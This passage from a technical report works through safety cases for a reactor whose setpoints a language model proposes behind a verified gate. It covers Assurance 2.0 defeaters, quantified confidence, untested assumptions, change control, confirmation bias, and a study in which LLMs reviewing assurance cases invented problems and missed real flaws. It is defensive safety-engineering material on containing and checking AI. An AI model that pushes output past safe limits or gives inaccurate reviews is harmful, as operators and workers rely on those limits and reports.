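None of these texts requires a safety case for the reactor. An owner could hold a valid SIL 2 certificate for the trip and a declaration of conformity for the stirrer without showing that the language model is contained. At a nuclear site in Britain, where the licence requires a safety case, the operator would also have to argue that the model is contained.

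### Whether safety functions should contain learned components

CISA and its partners argue against using language models to make safety decisions, citing their unreliability and fabricated answers. They add that auditors often can't reconstruct why a learned system reached a decision, and they are unsure whether current tools for explaining AI would be adequate in operational technology. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that industrial plants require.

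Standards committees have made the case for admitting learned components. TR 5469 is meant to help developers use AI appropriately within safety functions, because AI may offer new ways to reduce risk. Some hazards are too complex for an engineer to describe with equations. EUROGIP gives the example of a vision system that stops a machine when it detects a person. The system has to recognise people in different clothes, postures and lighting, and nobody can write a complete set of rules for that. The conditions in TR 5469 include restricting learning to the development phase and adding verification for whatever existing standards don't cover.

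The two positions conflict less over language models than they seem to, because if a language model is in class III, TR 5469 has no method for putting it in a safety function either. They disagree mainly about narrower learned components. Whether one of these belongs in a safety function depends on whether a conventional function could do the same job. A conventional function can handle the reactor's 95 °C trip, which needs only a thermometer and a comparison. A learned replacement would be harder to assure and would not measure the temperature any better.

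A learned function might still help by recognising a build-up of unreacted feed before the temperature rises. The owner could install it alongside the conventional trip and let it stop the feed early. TR 5469 assigns AI to level C, not A1, if it clearly provides additional risk reduction and its failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The owner would then have to calculate the plant's risk without crediting the learned function, and count the extra start-ups that its false alarms cause.

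## Untested assumptions, doubt and change

Someone has to decide whether the safety argument for the reactor is good enough, even if no regulator asks for a safety case. That reviewer has proofs, test counts and trip calculations for most of the six sub-claims. This evidence doesn't show how much doubt remains about the argument as a whole, and some of the assumptions have no evidence behind them.

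### Stating doubts and settling them

*Assurance 2.0* (Rushby and Bloomfield, 2021) proposed a stricter way to build and review safety-case arguments. Each step should be deductive, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. A side-claim states the condition that makes the step valid, such as "these are all the hazards". The reviewer accepts the argument only if no credible new information would change the judgement.

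The reviewer also asks how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of this is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where E is the evidence and C the claim. Suppose the claim is that the feed limiter notices when a pump loses its flow. A year with two healthy pumps looks the same whether the limiter is good or bad, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the year adds no support. A commissioning test that blocks one pump's flow distinguishes the two at once.

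*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to handle doubts about a safety case. A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "something is wrong here". After investigation, the doubt is either dismissed or developed into a defeater with its own argument and evidence. If that argument succeeds, the engineers must change the case and perhaps the plant, unless the flaw is small enough to accept as a residual risk. A refuted defeater stays on record for the next reviewer who has the same doubt. Until the doubt is resolved in one of these ways, the software that supports the method treats the challenged claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported.

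In the reactor example, a reviewer might challenge the pump count with the defeater "a running motor does not prove flow". The broken impeller confirms this defeater, so the engineers install a flow meter. The reviewer then objects that deposits could plug the meter. The engineers can refute this if tests show that a plugged meter reads zero, because the gate would then lower the feed. If a plugged meter keeps showing its last reading, the defeater stands. The engineers could reasonably accept a smaller flaw, such as a rounding error of 0.01 °C.

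The method doesn't specify how much doubt is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, points out that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds. The reactor's owner should set a threshold before the review, when nobody knows which doubts will remain.

In eliminative argumentation, engineers list the reasons why the system might be unsafe and try to eliminate each one. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein used this principle as a basis for judging confidence. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes eliminative argumentation's three types of defeater.

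| Type | Target | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | Steam can leak into the jacket and take the vessel past 90 °C |
| Undermining | The evidence | The workshop tested a new valve, not the fouled one |
| Undercutting | The inference | Correct gate code does not imply a safe vessel if the heat of reaction is wrong |

Goodenough and colleagues proposed reporting progress as a count, so 8|10 means engineers have resolved eight of ten defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The count also favors teams that identify fewer defeaters, because a team that thinks of only two and resolves both scores 2|2.

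### Five claims at 95%

The plant claim needs five of the six sub-claims: messages, gate, influence, fallback and change. The trip acts too late to support it. Suppose the reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five. In the worst case the five doubts never overlap, so they add up to 25% and leave 75%. For n necessary claims with confidences c₁, …, cₙ, the guaranteed minimum is

max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)),

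which here is 4.75 − 4 = 0.75. If the claims are independent, the confidences multiply, and 0.95⁵ is about 77%. If all five doubts have the same cause, so that the claims are all true or all false together, the figure is 95%. A shared cause therefore helps when every claim has to be true, although it hurts when one layer is meant to back up another. To guarantee 95% for the whole without knowing how the doubts are related, the reviewer would need 99% for each claim.

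Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for the effect of such doubt on risk. If P is the confidence that the argument is correct, then

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where R₁ is the risk if the argument is correct and R₂ the risk if it isn't. Suppose the reactor meets its target of 0.001 hazardous events a year if the argument is correct. If it isn't, the rate could rise to 0.02, the limit set by the trip's own failure rate. With 75% confidence, the expected rate is 0.00575, almost six times the target. Keeping it within a tenth of the target would take about 99.5% confidence.

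These figures look more exact than they are. The 95% is a reviewer's opinion, and the result depends on how the author divided the argument. Ten necessary claims at 95% guarantee only 50% confidence in the conclusion, even if together they have the same content as the original five. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because both give very low figures for large arguments and depend little on the argument's content. They keep the product for special cases, such as an argument whose steps must all succeed to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The reactor's five claims are also all necessary, so the objection to the rules is weaker here than the objection to the 95%.

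One way to combine two kinds of evidence for the same claim is to multiply their doubts. If testing leaves a 5% doubt about whether a program has unreachable code and an independent analysis leaves 10%, the combined doubt is 0.5%. The resulting 99.5% confidence is then multiplied by the confidence that the two methods are diverse enough. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, lower than the 95% from testing alone. Extra evidence that supports a claim shouldn't lower confidence in it, so an engineer needs to examine such a result before using it.

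Graydon and Holloway, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, objected to this line of work. They knew of little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. They also altered published examples to see how the results changed. In one, they lowered confidence that the hazard list was complete from 85% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Another method averaged a claim at 95% and one at 50% to get 72.5%. When they split the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each, the average rose to 90.9%.

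Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method would give 76.5% and 0.009% in the hazard-list example, and that a reviewer would reject the second case on logical grounds before calculating anything. They consider the split contrived, since each of the ten smaller claims would have less evidence behind it. The reply shows that their formulas behave sensibly on these examples, but it isn't the controlled trial that Graydon and Holloway found missing.

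Reviewers can still use numbers to find where more evidence would help most. But *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement, and a case that assigns 99% confidence to every part of its argument may still omit a hazard.

### Four assumptions without evidence

The Assurance 2.0 software treats a claim as true once someone has marked it as an assumption and written a justification. An untested assumption therefore doesn't appear as a gap in the diagram unless a reviewer attaches a defeater to it.

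**The safety case assumes that the hazard list is complete.** Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, as in the fatal 737 MCAS crashes, where the engineers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

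A second team can test the list by doing its own hazard analysis without seeing the first. Suppose the first team finds 40 hazards and the second 30, with 24 in common. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards, so it probably found about 60% of all the hazards, which puts the total at about 50. Together the teams have listed 46, so about four remain unfound. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same hazards, so the engineers should also compare every unplanned stop with the list. They can look for doubts they haven't considered in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which draws on published cases, though its usefulness to practitioners has yet to be tested.

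The containment claim assumes that the safe limits are right. The gate keeps the vessel below 90 °C, but the laboratory may have derived that limit from pure reactant, while the plant's feed contains rust that speeds up the reaction. A chemist can check by slowly warming feed from the plant's own tank in an insulated test vessel and recording the temperature at which it starts to heat itself. If that happens at 88 °C, the limit is too high, even though the gate enforces it correctly. The test needs repeating when the feed comes from a new supplier.

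**The sensors are accurate.** Engineers can check this by stopping the feed. With both pumps providing full cooling and no unreacted feed left, the vessel should cool by 0.9 °C per minute. A sensor that still reads 80 °C after five minutes, when the temperature should have fallen by 4.5 °C, is probably stuck, although the engineers should rule out a cooling failure first. This check doesn't find a sensor that always reads 2 °C too low, because its reading still falls by the right amount. Technicians can find that error during a shutdown by putting the sensor in a bath of known temperature.

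**The supplier reports model changes.** A plant owner who hosts the model can compare a hash of its files with the approved one. An owner who rents the model can only watch its behaviour, for instance by sending it the same test prompts every week. Answers to the same prompt vary even when nothing has changed, so the owner has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the model proposed 40 kg/min in 20% of 500 runs of one prompt, and in 30% of 500 later runs. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The test would miss a change that affects only other prompts, and the owner can't tell from the test whether the supplier changed the model, its settings or the servers.

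The fourth assumption matters less to the plant claim than the other three do, but the figures that depend on the model's behaviour, such as the number of demands on the trip, rely on it.

### What a change invalidates

The table lists what the reactor's engineers have to redo after four kinds of change. "Stands" applies only if they have confirmed that the change had no other effects.

| Evidence | New model version | New prompt | New tool for the model | Plant modification |
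|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema tests of the validator | Stands | Stands | Repeat if the tool sends messages | Repeat if units or ranges change |
| Proof of the gate's code | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands, but the rule may be wrong |
| Plant model behind the gate's rule | Stands | Stands | Stands | Check again |
| Isolation tests | Repeat | Stands | Repeat | Repeat if the network changes |
| Trials of the fallback | Stands | Stands | Repeat if the tool affects the process | Repeat |
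| Operators' catch rate | Measure again | Measure again | Measure again | Measure again if displays or duties change |
| Demand rate on the trip | Estimate again | Estimate again | Estimate again | Estimate again |
| Reliability of the trip | Stands | Stands | Stands if the tool can't reach the safety system | Recalculate if its parts or test interval change |
| Run of passes by the model | Restart | Restart | Restart | Restart if the model's inputs change |
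| Recorded proposals | Still test the gate | Still test the gate | Still test the gate | Need a new plant model |
| Verified control code | Stands | Stands | Stands if the tool can't alter it | Check against the new equipment |

The gate's code stays intact through all four changes, but it may no longer enforce the right rule. For example, if a new feedstock releases 12 kJ/kg instead of 10, the gate's coefficient for unreacted feed should rise from 0.02 to 0.024.

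A prompt change can affect safety, though it looks harmless because nobody touches the plant or the code. Adding "maximise output" could lead the model to run at 40 kg/min every day, the pattern that raised demands on the trip fivefold. Some changes to the plant, such as deposits forming in the cooling jacket, happen without a work order, so a change procedure that starts only when somebody files a form will miss them.

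Engineers also need to know which old doubts a change reopens. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording a rationale and an underlying assumption for each defeater, including those the reviewers dismissed. Suppose a reviewer dismissed the doubt about a steam leak because the steam line is always isolated during a run. Anyone who later wants steam during a run can search the cards and see that this reopens the doubt.

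### Cases that update with the system

People can't update a paper safety case fast enough when a supplier changes its model every few weeks, so Bloomfield and Rushby want more automation. In a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, teams stored engineering documents as structured data so that tools could feed new results into a case. They report that this is feasible, though some of the tools are still immature.

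In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes a "living" safety case for AI software, built from machine-readable assertions. Each assertion has six parts: a property, a description, a metric, a value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a hash of the exact file that the assertion describes. For the reactor's gate, the metric might be the number of verdicts that differ from those of an independently written program, with a value of zero and a heat of reaction of 10 kJ/kg as the context. A new version of the gate has a different hash, so the old assertion doesn't cover it. Rules derive assertions for a combined system from those for its parts, and software blocks any release that breaks the safety policy. Zhao demonstrated this with a prototype for a system that retrieves documents to answer questions.

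The combination rules need the same scrutiny as any other inference. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and the software gives the pair the lower score, which Zhao calls conservative. An owner couldn't use that rule to combine confidence in claims that must all be true. With five such claims, each held with 95% confidence, the rule would give 95% confidence that all five are true. That is the highest possible figure, and only 75% is guaranteed.

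Automatic updates also work only for changes that the software can detect. Deposits in a cooling jacket have no hash to check, so they would not trigger an update, and neither would a hazard that nobody has thought of. A display that stays green through such a change could make engineers more complacent than a document they know is out of date.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod Review

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave, who called the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found it full of errors, essentially a paperwork exercise and virtually worthless as a safety tool. His remedy was to remind people that safety cases are "about managing risk, not assuming safety".

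Nancy Leveson's criticisms of safety cases are probably the best known, and she examines the approach in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* puts confirmation bias first among her objections. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and the regulator may then adopt their mindset instead of challenging it. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the Nimrod accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. On that reading, a safety case can do harm by taking up time that engineers could have spent making the system safe.

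Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, consider confirmation bias a credible risk, but they reject as false the criticism that engineers write the case only at the end of development. They add that people could ask the same questions of any safety activity. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. A later message on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. However, these are one person's impressions, and a colleague who shares the assessors' bias might not notice it.

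Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software company BlackBerry QNX describes asking its engineers to argue that the system is unsafe, so that the bias leads them to doubts instead of reassurance. This is the company's account of its own practice, and it doesn't measure how many more flaws the engineers found.

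The reactor's owner can adopt the practice without settling the dispute. Whoever writes the defeaters should not report to the manager who wants the language model in service, and should have authority to keep a defeater open past the planned start date.

### Language models as reviewers

A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages, so engineers would like software to help review it. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump. The models reviewed each case against four criteria: whether the argument was comprehensible, followed the notation, was expressed fully enough, and withstood criticism. Three prompt styles and five runs of each combination produced 960 reviews.

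The models' average ratings of the cases ranged from 2.5 to 3.75, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect). But the models hardly agreed with one another beyond chance. Their 12 agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is chance, and nine were negative. Such scores can be misleadingly low when most ratings are close together, which may have been the case here.

One of the researchers then rated all the reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 did best overall, averaging 1.95 when the prompt contained step-by-step instructions and an example. With only a basic prompt, it averaged 2.92 and GPT-4o averaged 3.59. For criticising the argument, which finding defeaters requires, usefulness was only middling even with detailed prompts, at 2.7 to 3.55.

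The models sometimes invented problems and missed real ones. The infusion pump's case used the label G3 for two different claims, one with supporting evidence and one without, and Gemini reported that both lacked support. All four models missed some undeveloped claims. They also objected to evidence in documents that the researchers hadn't given them. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but not replace them.

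All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The study also had no list of known flaws to compare the reviews with, so it can't show what share of the flaws the models found. The reactor's owner could measure that by planting flaws in a copy of the safety case, such as a missing side-claim or a test report for the wrong valve, and counting how many a model reports. The human reviewers should get the same copy, because their catch rate is just as uncertain.
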